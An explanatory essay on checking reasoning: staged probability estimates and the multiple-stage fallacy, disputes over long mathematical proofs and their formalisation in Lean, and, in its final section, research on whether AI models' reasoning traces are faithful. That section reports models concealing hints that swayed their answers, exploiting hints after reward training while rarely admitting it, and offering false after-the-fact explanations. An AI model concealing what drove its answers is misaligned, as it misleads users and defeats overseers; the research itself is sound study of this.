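Estimating in parts improved accuracy for five of the six very large numbers, though for two of them, athletic shoes and men's trousers, the improvement could have been due to chance. It reduced accuracy for three of the four smaller numbers. MacGregor and Armstrong explain that the parts have to be easier to estimate than the whole, and that errors in different parts should not all go in the same direction. If two parts are each 20 per cent too high, their product is 44 per cent too high. For the Argentine immigrants,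 people disagreed about each part as much as they did about the total. The calculation also used the population of the United States, which someone making a real estimate could look up, but the median estimate of it was off by a factor of nearly two.

People who estimated a quantity from its parts were slightly less confident than those who guessed it outright, but their estimates were no more likely to be close to the truth. They expected 33 per cent of their estimates to be within 10 per cent of the true value, and 9 per cent were. Those who guessed outright expected 39 per cent to be that close, and 11 per cent were. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend using parts only when the quantity is both very large and very uncertain, and when people agree more closely about the parts than about the whole.

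Breaking up a possibility can also change how likely it seems, even without new information. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argued in *Support Theory* (1994) that people judge a possibility more likely when someone spells out what it includes, and less likely when someone spells out the alternatives. For example, people give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", which means the same thing. The list might seem to hint at the right answer, so the researchers also used arbitrary categories. They asked people to take the last digit of their phone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The estimates for all the digits added up to more than 100 per cent.

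Karmarkar (2022) describes similar results in later research, including a study in which listing the ways a patient might survive made survival seem more likely. The effect may depend on what the list contains. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski varied how typical the listed examples were and did not get the results the theory predicts. Still, a critic who asks whether a step might fail through a bad measurement, a wrong formula or something else may get a higher estimate of the risk than one who only asks whether it might fail.

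### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver estimated that Donald Trump had a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and, according to the extract in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015), reached his figure by giving Trump a 50 per cent chance at each one. Multiplying the six chances together gives 1/64, or about 1.6 per cent, but Trump won the nomination.

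*Multiple-Stage Fallacy* uses this as its main example of a general mistake, in which someone lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a modest probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny number. The outcome alone can't show that Silver made a mistake, because things with a 2 per cent chance sometimes happen. The better evidence is what his numbers imply about the later stages. By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four. Two more at 50 per cent each would have given him a 25 per cent chance, but prediction markets put it at about 75 per cent. (Political Wire's *Trump has to win on first ballot* (2016) quotes Silver's slightly lower figure of about 70 per cent for that time.)

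A candidate who survives several stages has given evidence of his strength, which should raise his chance of surviving the next. Suppose, for example, that Trump was either a strong candidate, with a 90 per cent chance at every stage, or a weak one, with a 40 per cent chance, and that the odds were 4 to 1 that he was weak. His chance of passing the first stage would then be 50 per cent, the figure Silver used, but each success would make it more likely that he was strong.

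| Stage | Silver's estimate | In the example, given that he passed the earlier stages |
|---|---|---|
| Free-for-all | 50% | 50% |
| Heightened scrutiny | 50% | 58% |
| Iowa and New Hampshire | 50% | 68% |
| Winnowing | 50% | 77% |
| Delegate accumulation | 50% | 83% |
| Endgame | 50% | 87% |
| All six | 1.6% | 11% |

After four stages, the example gives Trump a 72 per cent chance. Other assumptions would give other results, so the agreement with the markets proves nothing. But the example shows that a forecaster can start with the same 50 per cent as Silver and reach an answer seven times as high as his.

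Silver's later view was close to 11 per cent. In a passage quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), he called 2 per cent too low and 10 or 15 per cent entirely appropriate. Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, reports his admission that the early percentages were "subjective odds" and did not come from a statistical model. Silver had thought there was too little history to build one, since the modern nomination process dates only from 1972. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, replied that the data had long pointed towards Trump and that Silver had gone beyond the data.

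*A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* (Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam, 2016) offers a check that needs no hindsight. Each of the 17 candidates faced a similar series of obstacles. If each had a 1-in-64 chance, their chances would add up to only about 27 per cent, although one of them was almost certain to win. Silver could have answered that some obstacles were special to Trump, but Trump was also ahead in the polls. Anyone who makes an estimate in stages can likewise check whether the chances of all the rival outcomes add up to about 100 per cent.

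### When multiplying stages is sound

Multiplying the stages is not itself a mistake. For any events A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The formula works even if the events are dependent, but the forecaster has to imagine that A and B have already happened and ask what else would probably be true then. Silver's phrase was "surviving each subsequent stage", so he may well have intended his percentages this way but not raised them enough.

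Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that every stage is necessary. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam point out that losing one stage need not end a campaign, as when Trump lost Iowa. If a candidate who fails at a 50 per cent stage still has a one-in-five chance of recovering, the chance of getting through that stage is 60 per cent. The chance of getting through all six is then nearly 5 per cent, three times as high as without recovery. Similarly, a conclusion with two independent proofs still stands if one contains an error, whereas the rule in Ought's experiment was to reject a claim as soon as any step failed.

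Even with the right structure, people are reluctant to give very high probabilities. *Multiple-Stage Fallacy* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and AI, who argues that people's estimates tend towards the middle, so a critic can make anything seem unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. If ten stages each have a 99 per cent chance, the chance of all ten is about 90 per cent. Someone who gives each stage 90 per cent instead, because 99 sounds overconfident, will arrive at about 35 per cent.

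This applies to the twenty-step model as well. A reader who assumes a 5 per cent chance of error per step instead of 2 will think the derivation is probably wrong somewhere, while a reader who assumes half a per cent will be about 90 per cent sure that it is right. Few people could distinguish these three rates by intuition, so the model is better for comparing ways of checking than for deciding whether a given proof is correct.

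*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns of the opposite mistake, in which someone can make an event seem likely by listing many ways it could happen. If there are ten independent routes with a 1 per cent chance each, the chance that at least one occurs is about 10 per cent. If someone hesitates to go below 5 per cent for any route, the total rises to about 40 per cent.

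Yudkowsky concluded that people should give up this style of estimate. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman disagrees. Yudkowsky's other example of failure was Kaufman's own staged estimate of whether cryonics would work, meaning whether people frozen after death could be revived. Kaufman replies that he had wanted the answer to be yes and had decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up. He thinks that listing the stages makes people consider what has to happen, which protects them from the common mistake of underestimating how long or difficult a plan will be. Even if both estimates were bad, two examples don't show how often the method fails.

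Splitting a forecast into stages can also expose beliefs that don't fit together. On 1 April 2016, as Political Wire quotes him, Silver noted that bettors gave Trump a 56 per cent chance of the nomination and put the chance that the party convention would need more than one ballot at 63 per cent. Even if Trump was certain to win any convention that ended on the first ballot, that accounts for only 37 of the 56 percentage points. The other 19 must come from conventions with several ballots, so the bettors gave him at least a 30 per cent chance in those (19/63). Silver thought this made little sense. Anyone who thinks 30 per cent is too high has to change one of the bettors' numbers, though the arithmetic doesn't show which one was wrong.

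## What has settled disputes over long proofs, and what has not?

Long proofs are a harder test of step-by-step checking than short puzzles or forecasts. They can be hundreds of pages long, few people are qualified to read them, and their authors are often highly respected. Four cases from the past forty years differ in who was confident, what others could check, and what changed people's minds.

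### Voevodsky's mistakes

Some long proofs cause no dispute because nobody looks for mistakes in them. Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, describes an example from his own work in *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014). From 1993, several groups of mathematicians studied one of his papers in seminars and built on it, but none of them noticed that the proof of a key lemma was wrong. Voevodsky found out only in 1999–2000, when he lectured on the material in Princeton and the mathematician Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. The lemma could not be repaired as stated, but Voevodsky proved a weaker and more complicated one that was enough for every application, and he published the corrected argument in 2006.

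Voevodsky took even longer to accept another mistake. Around 1990, he and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem about ∞-groupoids, algebraic structures meant to capture the shape of a space. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument that the theorem could not be true. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar criticism and convinced each other that it didn't apply. Voevodsky remained sure that they were right until the autumn of 2013.

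Voevodsky blamed the delay partly on the form of Simpson's objection. Simpson had a counterexample but could not say which step of the original proof was wrong, so other mathematicians had two difficult arguments with incompatible conclusions and no easy way to tell which contained the mistake. The other cause was the authors' reputations. Researchers stopped using the theorem, but nobody pressed the authors about it. Edward Nelson withdrew his claim about arithmetic much faster, because Terence Tao could show him where his proof failed.

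Voevodsky also describes a mistake in an influential paper that Spencer Bloch published in 1986. Andrei Suslin soon found that the proof of an early lemma failed, which left most of the paper unsupported. The replacement argument, made public in 1993, needed thirty pages where Bloch had written one paragraph that readers might easily have taken for a single routine step.

Voevodsky concluded that readers hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust its author, the argument is hard to check, and it resembles others they know to be correct. Such readers rely mostly on the author, even when they have the whole derivation. Two errors came to light in Voevodsky's own papers, which number about 60, and one was found because Deligne was unusually thorough. Nautilus magazine calls this record "not a bad margin", but it includes only the errors that were found. Voevodsky decided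 that the only lasting remedy was for computers to verify proofs, an idea that was then almost taboo among mathematicians.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid greengrocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74 per cent of the space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. They argued that a denser packing must contain a cluster of balls matching one of several thousand networks of points and lines, and they used computers to rule these networks out. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) describes the original as a long mathematical text with three major pieces of computer code.

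The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Hales's proof to twelve referees. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla* reports that after four years they said they were 99 per cent sure it was correct. The editor wrote to Hales that the referees could not certify the proof and never would, because they had run out of energy. They had found no fatal error, but they doubted the proof because nobody had checked enough of it. Rereading the text would not have helped much, since so much of the argument lay in the computer's calculations.

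The 99 per cent figure is hard to interpret. Fischhoff and colleagues found people badly overconfident when they gave such odds. Specialists who have spent four years on a proof should do much better, but no panel had judged enough proofs of this kind to have a track record. The *Annals* published a shortened version in 2005, and the full proof appeared elsewhere in 2006.

Hales had already announced a different solution in January 2003, a project called Flyspeck to produce a proof that proof assistants could check from beginning to end. He expected it to take about twenty years of work. He rewrote the text as a "blueprint" for the people who would translate it, and a team spread over several countries finished in August 2014. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams, Bauer and colleagues, 2015) divides the argument into a main statement and three claims that take heavy computation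 to establish. The main statement is that the conjecture follows from those claims, which concern the list of networks, the linear calculations that eliminate them, and a large collection of inequalities. A computer can check the main statement in about five hours, while the inequalities took about 5,000 hours of processor time.

Because of this division, nobody had to judge the text and the computations together. A mathematician could accept that the three claims imply the conjecture while doubting one of them, and programmers could work on the inequalities without mastering the geometry. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* ends with a list of errata in the original. None of them overturned the theorem, so the referees were right about the conjecture, although the text they read contained errors.

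### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Peter Scholze, who won a Fields Medal in 2018, doubted one of his own theorems. He and Dustin Clausen had been rebuilding parts of analysis, the theory behind calculus, on new foundations, and much depended on this statement, which Scholze (2020) gives in *Liquid tensor experiment*. If 0 < p′ < p ≤ 1, S is a profinite set and V is a p-Banach space, then

Ext^i(M_p′(S), V) = 0 for every i ≥ 1

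Here M_p′(S) is a space of measures. Roughly, the Ext groups record obstructions to fitting this space and V together in the simplest way, and the theorem is that there are none. De Moura (2025), the creator of Lean, quotes Scholze as saying that he had been obsessed with the proof for much of 2019, that he thought nobody else had dared to look at its details, and that he still had "some small lingering doubts". In December 2020 Scholze challenged users of proof assistants to formalise it.

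Johan Commelin led the team that took up the challenge, later together with Adam Topaz. The first step was to translate the statement they would have to prove. By 20 January 2021, Commelin (2021) reported in *liquid tensor experiment* that he, Topaz and Kevin Buzzard had done this, and that the remaining work split into two independent strands. He listed the proof of "Theorem 9.4" first. According to Commelin's slides (2023), Scholze had named this theorem as the main technical ingredient he was unsure about. The checkers could therefore see from Scholze's account of his own reasoning where a mistake was most likely, although the account gave them no reason to believe the proof.

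The team finished that part by June 2021. Scholze then announced that they had verified everything he had been unsure of, although the full theorem took another year. He also described an oversight that had alarmed him. The proof measures the size of certain objects by a greatest lower bound, and it had tacitly assumed that some element attains the bound, which need not happen. Fixing this took only very small changes, but it was the kind of oversight he had worried about, and he thought someone checking the proof informally would probably have missed it. The team announced that they had verified the full theorem in *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022) on 14 July, a year and a half after the challenge.

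Formalising the proof also gave Scholze an explanation of why it worked. When he wrote it, he had not understood why it needed a detour from the real numbers to a more complicated number system. To formalise a standard lemma, the team had to work out a good deal of convex geometry, the study of shapes without dents. This work showed him that the detour turns a problem about dented shapes over the real numbers into one about shapes without dents over the whole numbers.

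According to de Moura, the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. At each point, Lean displays what the user has proved and what remains to be proved, so someone can work on one step without keeping the whole argument in mind. When the text was unclear, the team could ask Scholze for a more detailed argument, and he supplied one, which is more help than most authors get. Quanta (2021) reports that Commelin had first asked Scholze to vouch publicly for the importance of the work, and Scholze replied that it might be his most important theorem to date.

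### The abc conjecture and Corollary 3.12

The abc conjecture is about equations a + b = c in which a, b and c are positive whole numbers with no common factor. The product of the different primes that divide a, b or c, each counted once, is usually larger than c. For 4 + 11 = 15, the product is 2 × 3 × 5 × 11 = 330. An exception is 3 + 125 = 128, where the product is 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. The conjecture is that, for any fixed power greater than 1, the product raised to that power is less than c in only finitely many cases.

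In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four long papers that claimed to prove the abc conjecture using inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), which he had developed largely alone. His reputation was high, and Phys.org's *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)* (2020) recalls that many mathematicians assumed the proof was sound and they only had to catch up with him. Workshops in 2015 and 2016 did not bring most of them any closer to understanding it. Spektrum's *Streit unter Mathematikern* describes a very unusual style, with pages of cryptic definitions followed by brief proofs saying that the result follows from the definitions.

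The dispute soon centred on one step in the third paper, where Mochizuki derives Corollary 3.12 from Theorem 3.11. If the corollary is true, the abc conjecture follows. In *On the Formalization of IUT*, Mochizuki (2026) gives a simplified picture of the idea, using two copies of a number system and linking each number x in one copy to x^N in the other. The link preserves multiplication but not addition. For N = 2, (3 × 4)² equals 3² × 4², but (3 + 4)² is 49, while 3² + 4² is 25. Mochizuki says he can still describe both copies inside a "common container", up to a small error.

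Suppose that h is the height, a measure of the size of the numbers involved. The link multiplies it by N. If the common description allows the two heights to differ by at most C, then

Nh ≤ h + C, and so h ≤ C / (N − 1)

With N = 11 and C = 50, for example, the height can be at most 5. Mochizuki needs this kind of bound on the height to prove the abc conjecture.

In March 2018, Scholze and Jakob Stix, a specialist in Mochizuki's own field, spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with him. Afterwards they wrote in *Why abc is still a conjecture* that the step contains a serious gap that nobody could repair. In the simplified picture, they object that the two copies measure height in different units. Keeping track of the conversion factor N gives only Nh = Nh, while dropping it gives Nh = h, which is false unless h is zero. To blur the difference between the copies enough to avoid a contradiction,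 C would have to be at least (N − 1)h, and the bound would then give no more than h ≤ h.

Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had treated distinct objects as the same. Two identical ladders joined end to end can illustrate his point. The top of the lower ladder is at the bottom of the upper one, so someone who treated them as one ladder because they are identical would conclude that its top is its bottom. The contradiction would come from merging the ladders, not from joining them. Mochizuki (2021), in *On the Essential Logical Structure of Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory*, calls his critics the "redundant copies school". Scholze and Stix would answer that they merged the copies only because the labels that distinguish them make no difference to the argument.

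Both replies are reasonable in principle, because people do make mistakes by merging things they should keep apart, and they do hide missing arguments behind labels. Which of these happened at Corollary 3.12 depends on exactly what the objects in that step are, and the parties could not agree on that.

### Why meetings and publication did not help

Both sides left Kyoto as confident as before. A reader's comment on Woit's *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* quotes Scholze in 2020 as saying that "there is just no way that anything like what Mochizuki does can work". Mochizuki thinks the logic of the disputed part is very simple. Both had excellent track records, so their opposing certainty gives an outsider little reason to favor either side. Scholze's readiness to doubt his own theorem makes his certainty slightly better evidence, but Mochizuki had spent far longer with this particular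 theory.

In his 2026 report, Mochizuki says why he thinks explanation failed. When he tells mathematicians that the logic is elementary, some feel insulted and others cannot believe that so strong a result could follow from it. When he tells them to study the papers in detail, they say they won't spend the time without some assurance that the theory is correct. His description of the deadlock seems fair, and sceptics could accept most of it. They would add that an author can break the deadlock by writing out the disputed step so that a specialist can follow it, and that in their view he has not.

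Publication changed few minds. The journal of Mochizuki's own institute accepted his papers in 2020 and published them in 2021. He was its editor-in-chief, although the other editors said he had taken no part in the decision. The referees were satisfied, but Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reports that most specialists still regard the abc conjecture as open. Most mathematicians believed Kepler's conjecture had been proved, although the referees had been unable to finish checking the proof. In both cases, other mathematicians gave more weight to what they knew of the checking than to the journal's decision.

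A few people rejected both positions. Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, argues that different versions of arithmetic of the kind Mochizuki needs exist, but that Mochizuki's papers don't show how to exhibit them or establish their properties. Joshi says his own theory fills this gap. Neither Mochizuki nor Scholze accepted his earlier claim to have completed the proof.

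### Attempts to formalise the disputed step

On 31 March 2026 the ZEN Mathematics Center in Japan announced the LANA project, which had been working in secret since 2023. One of its aims is to test Mochizuki's theory in Lean. ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026) contains statements from the project's members, who include Commelin and Topaz from the Liquid Tensor Experiment and Yuichiro Hoshi, a colleague of Mochizuki who took part in the 2018 discussions. When people had asked Commelin whether Lean could settle the dispute, he had said that it should be tried only with Japanese experts in the theory on the team.

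The members spent more than a year discussing the theory before they could formalise the disputed part. Topaz said they kept meeting the same obstacle from different directions. They could now state it precisely enough to write it in Lean, but could not get past it. He did not yet know whether it was a gap in the proof or a limit of their understanding. Hoshi had tried to explain how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11. He acknowledged that many members still felt there was an insurmountable wall at that point, and he blamed his own explanations.

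Not every member had started out as a sceptic. Kiran Kedlaya, an American number theorist, said he had come to think that the contradiction Scholze and Stix reported resulted from a miscommunication, and he considered the question open. He was prepared to use his standing to promote the proof if the project found it correct. The team's difficulty is therefore better evidence than another objection from people who had already rejected the theory. But most of its members share a background in conventional arithmetic geometry, so they could also share a blind spot.

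LANA published an interim report in July 2026. The physicist and mathematician Peter Woit, a long-standing sceptic, wrote in *Various and Sundry* that the report identifies a precise gap at the point where Scholze and Stix had objected. He was puzzled that LANA calls the gap a "wall". The word leaves open the possibility that the readers are at fault. By Woit's account, Mochizuki says at that point that two different things are the same, and LANA sees no argument for this. This is almost the reverse of Mochizuki's complaint that Scholze and Stix equate things that differ.

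Mochizuki's research group is writing its own Lean code. In his April report he divides the work into five stages and says that the group is still in the early, "skeletal" part of the first, which covers the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. He had not released the code. He says that it already records the logic of the last part of the theory in a way nobody can deny, and that it ended the usual deadlock with mathematicians who knew Lean well but knew little of IUT. He doesn't name them, but if he means LANA's members, they had described the outcome quite differently in March.

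The two projects also use Lean for different purposes. LANA is meant to find out whether the theory is correct, while Mochizuki, who is sure that it is, values Lean mainly as a way to communicate it.

The work involved no longer explains why a proof remains unformalised. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* (2026) reports that an AI model translated the proof of that theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in eleven days. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that no human could read it all, but that the organisation that develops Lean declared full confidence in it the next day. Mochizuki expects that machines could do much of the later stages of formalising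 his proof, which rest on mathematics that many people understand. He thinks his own group will have to write most of the code for the first two stages.

### When the parties dispute what a step says

Splitting a proof into steps narrowed down all these problems, but in different ways. Scholze could point to the theorem he was unsure of, and he and the team agreed on its statement. In the Kepler proof, everyone agreed on what the computer programs were supposed to establish. Simpson and Voevodsky had no agreed step to examine, and their disagreement lasted fifteen years. In the case of the abc conjecture, critics and supporters have long agreed on which part of the proof is in dispute, but they interpret Mochizuki's argument there differently.

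A proof assistant can help with this sort of disagreement because the author has to spell out what ordinary prose leaves vague. Lean treats two copies of a number system as different objects. To carry a statement from one to the other, the author must supply a map between them and prove that it preserves whatever the statement depends on. The disagreement over whether the two copies are "really" the same then becomes a question about a particular map, and if that map multiplies heights by N, the factor has to appear in the code.

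The parties still have to agree that the code expresses the original argument. People can make almost any step valid by writing the doubtful part into its premises. Mochizuki's code covers the step from what he calls "3.11.5" to Corollary 3.12, and he acknowledges that "3.11.5" never appears in the original papers. He made it by moving part of the proof of Corollary 3.12 into Theorem 3.11. This is a legitimate way to organise a proof, and the remaining step may well be as simple as he says, but sceptics will want to see how he gets to 3.11.5. He partly agrees, saying that this first stage, properly understood, just shows that the real interest lies in the second, the proof of Theorem 3.11 itself.

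Lean is much more likely to end the dispute in Mochizuki's favour than against him. A complete Lean proof of the abc conjecture would establish it even for people who reject his theory, because the conjecture involves only whole numbers, primes and powers, and both sides agree on what it means. The proof would not have to match his papers, just as OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations apparently differs from the paper published with it. But if LANA never gets past the wall, Mochizuki can still say its members misunderstood him, and a formal proof that Corollary 3.12 is false would persuade his supporters only if they accepted its translation of his definitions.

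## Is an AI model's written reasoning a ground for trusting its answer?

Many AI models write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. A trace is faithful if it describes what produced the answer. Readers need a faithful trace to predict how the model will behave next time. If they only want to know whether this answer is true, they need a valid derivation, which even an unfaithful trace can contain.

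In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the model combined something like a lookup table, for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, with other parts that calculate. But when the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, in which 6 + 9 makes 15, the 1 carries over, and 3 + 5 + 1 makes 9. This is a false account of what happened inside the model, but it is a valid derivation of 95, and a reader can check it without knowing anything about Claude.

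A trace can also fail in both respects. Barez and colleagues describe models that make a mistake in one step and silently correct it later. A model working out the perimeter of a right-angled triangle might write that the longest side is 16, then add 13 to the other two sides without comment and get the right answer. The written steps don't lead to that answer, so something else must have produced it. And a model could make a bad inference and record it accurately, which would give a faithful trace with an invalid derivation. (Barez and colleagues would not call that trace faithful, because their definition also requires the reasoning to be correct.)

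Faithfulness matters most when a claim has no derivation that a reader could check. If a model diagnoses an illness from a scan, its trace might list features of the image even though the model relied on something irrelevant, and a doctor who can't see those features can't correct for that. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model. The figures were 16 of 42 for papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 for papers on autonomous systems.

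### Planted hints

Researchers usually test faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint added to the prompt, such as a remark that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should mention the hint.

Anthropic ran the best-known version in 2025, with six kinds of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that the traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint that had changed the answer only 25 per cent of the time, and those of DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Traces that omitted such a hint were longer on average than traces that mentioned it, so length is not a sign of candour. When further training rewarded the models for exploiting hints, they did so more often, but their traces mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

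Barez and colleagues describe a case in which the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and the remark "the answer is 4". The model wrote several steps of working that used invented arithmetic to arrive at 4. A reader who knew nothing about the hint could still have caught this by checking the arithmetic. Valid steps from true premises can't lead to a false answer, so if a hint has led a model to a wrong answer, any derivation of it in the trace must contain a false premise or an invalid step. Checking the derivation protects only readers who can find the fault. On a question about history or medicine, the trace may consist mainly of premises that the reader has to take on trust.

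Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which outsiders can download and run. He used 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The share of traces that mentioned an influential hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025. How a model was trained predicted this share better than its size did. The share also varied with the kind of hint, and was about 54 per cent when the hint was that somebody favoured a particular answer.

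These rates also depend on how the traces are classified. Young had earlier applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 traces, and the resulting rates differed by up to 13 percentage points. The difference between 25 per cent in one study and 90 per cent in another therefore may not be due entirely to better models.

Other tests show how much the result varies with the cue. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) began each prompt with easy questions with a black square beside the right answer, then put a square beside one option of the real question. When the square affected the answer, the best ordinary model mentioned it in 3 per cent of cases, against 17 to 35 per cent for three models trained to write long reasoning traces. Young also cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints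 but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

Young's keyword count has the most practical consequence for ordinary users. He found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the traces but only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers. He suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised, but the acknowledgement may be missing simply because answers are short and leave most things out. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

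### Do the words do any work?

A hint test shows that something is missing from a trace, but not whether the model used what it did write. To study this, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University trained small models from scratch, so that they controlled every trace the models learned from. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) used mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. A standard search algorithm, A*, solved each maze and logged every cell it considered. The models learned to write such a log and then a path to the goal. Because these logs have exact rules, a program could check every line the models wrote in them.

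Models trained on paths alone solved 10 per cent of new mazes of the same type, and models trained on correct logs solved 80 per cent. The researchers then shuffled the logs so that each maze came with another maze's log. Models trained on the shuffled logs solved 83 per cent, although they never wrote a valid log. With looser, cave-like mazes, models trained on shuffled logs solved 89 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for those trained on correct logs.

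Even models trained only on correct logs sometimes wrote an invalid log followed by a correct path. This was rare on familiar mazes, but in a separate experiment with longer searches it happened in nearly half of the successful cases. The group's position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), objects to calling such text reasoning at all. Kambhampati compares it instead to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the words hardly matter as long as they help one remember.

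The maze models had only about 380 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and were trained only on mazes. The researchers report broadly similar results after retraining a general model with 8 billion parameters. But a model can learn from shuffled logs and still use what it has just written when it answers, and other experiments suggest that general models do. For 2,000 questions, *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) replaced two models' traces just before they answered. The table shows how often they answered correctly.

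| Trace the model had when answering | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 48.0% | 53.1% |
| None | 37.9% | 43.3% |
| An unrelated one | 7.2% | 8.7% |

The models must have been using the content of the reasoning traces, because they did far worse with an unrelated trace than with no trace. If the content hadn't mattered, they should have done about equally well in both cases.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted sentences into models' reasoning traces. For example, they asked for the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, a list that almost always includes Einstein, and added a line in the model's voice about avoiding him. The line gave either a mild reason (pseudoscientific groups have exploited his name) or a deranged one (he is a human, and the writer hates humans). With the deranged reason, DeepSeek-R1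 still named the expected item, such as Einstein, in 26 per cent of its lists, and two Qwen models did so in about 8 per cent.

The researchers then asked why Einstein was missing. After the deranged reason, the three models gave the inserted line as the cause in 5, 18 and 1 per cent of cases. More often they gave a more respectable reason, such as wanting to represent a diversity of fields. They cited the inserted line more often when it contained the mild reason, and one model did so 71 per cent of the time. The criterion was strict, and people don't normally insert such lines, so the exact rates don't apply to everyday use. But the explanations were less reliable than the traces, much as people's reports after the fact are less reliable than what they say while thinking aloud. A user who asks a chatbot "How did you get that?" gets an after-the-fact explanation of this kind.

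Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measured the effect of each step in a trace separately. They slightly altered the numbers in a step, cut the trace off there, and prompted the model for its answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier steps altered as well. The score of a step is the average of the two effects:

score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

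Here "change" means the change in the probability the model assigns to its original answer. Suppose altering a step lowers this probability from 92 to 91.8 per cent in the first case and from 31 to 30.4 per cent in the second. The score is then ½ (0.002 + 0.006), or 0.004. Zhao and colleagues call steps with minimal effect "decorative", and report the share of steps that score 0.005 or less.

On a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60 per cent of the steps Qwen3.6-35B wrote were decorative by this measure, compared with about 35 per cent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps and prompting the model again hardly reduced its accuracy.

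This makes a trace less useful for learning how the model works, but it is little evidence about whether the derivation is sound. A decorative step can still be correct and useful to the reader. For example, a model may be able to multiply 17 by 24 without writing it down, but the reader needs that line to follow the argument. A high score doesn't mean that a step is right either, because the formula ignores whether the step pushed the model towards the correct answer or away from it.

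### Newer models and harder tasks

Defenders of reasoning models say that much of the criticism is out of date. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI puts the word "scientific" in "big, big air quotes" when he talks about the critical papers. One of them, a 2025 paper from Apple, reported a "complete accuracy collapse" under surprisingly simple conditions. Bubeck attributes the collapse to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have it.

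He may be right about Apple's result, but it concerned whether models can solve certain problems, not whether their traces are faithful. The newer evidence on faithfulness is mixed. Some recent models mention hints far more often than the models of early 2025 did, and larger models tend to write fewer decorative steps, but Zhao and colleagues found many such steps in models released in 2026. The strongest commercial models are harder to judge because OpenAI has not published raw traces since it introduced its reasoning models in 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. Outsiders can therefore run these tests only on other models, and the researchers Quanta spoke to accept that the results may not apply to the strongest commercial ones.

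Another reply is that hint tests use tasks that don't require written reasoning. A model can follow a hint without writing down any steps, so its text can be about something else. If a task is too long for the model to do without writing down intermediate results, those results have to be in the text, and a reader can see at least some of what the answer depended on. Young credits Baker and colleagues with a related argument, that traces can be very informative for people monitoring a model even if they don't mirror its computation exactly. He also cites experiments in which researchers shortened or corrupted the traces of Claude models. The effect on the answers varied greatly between tasks, as one would expect if only some tasks need the written steps.

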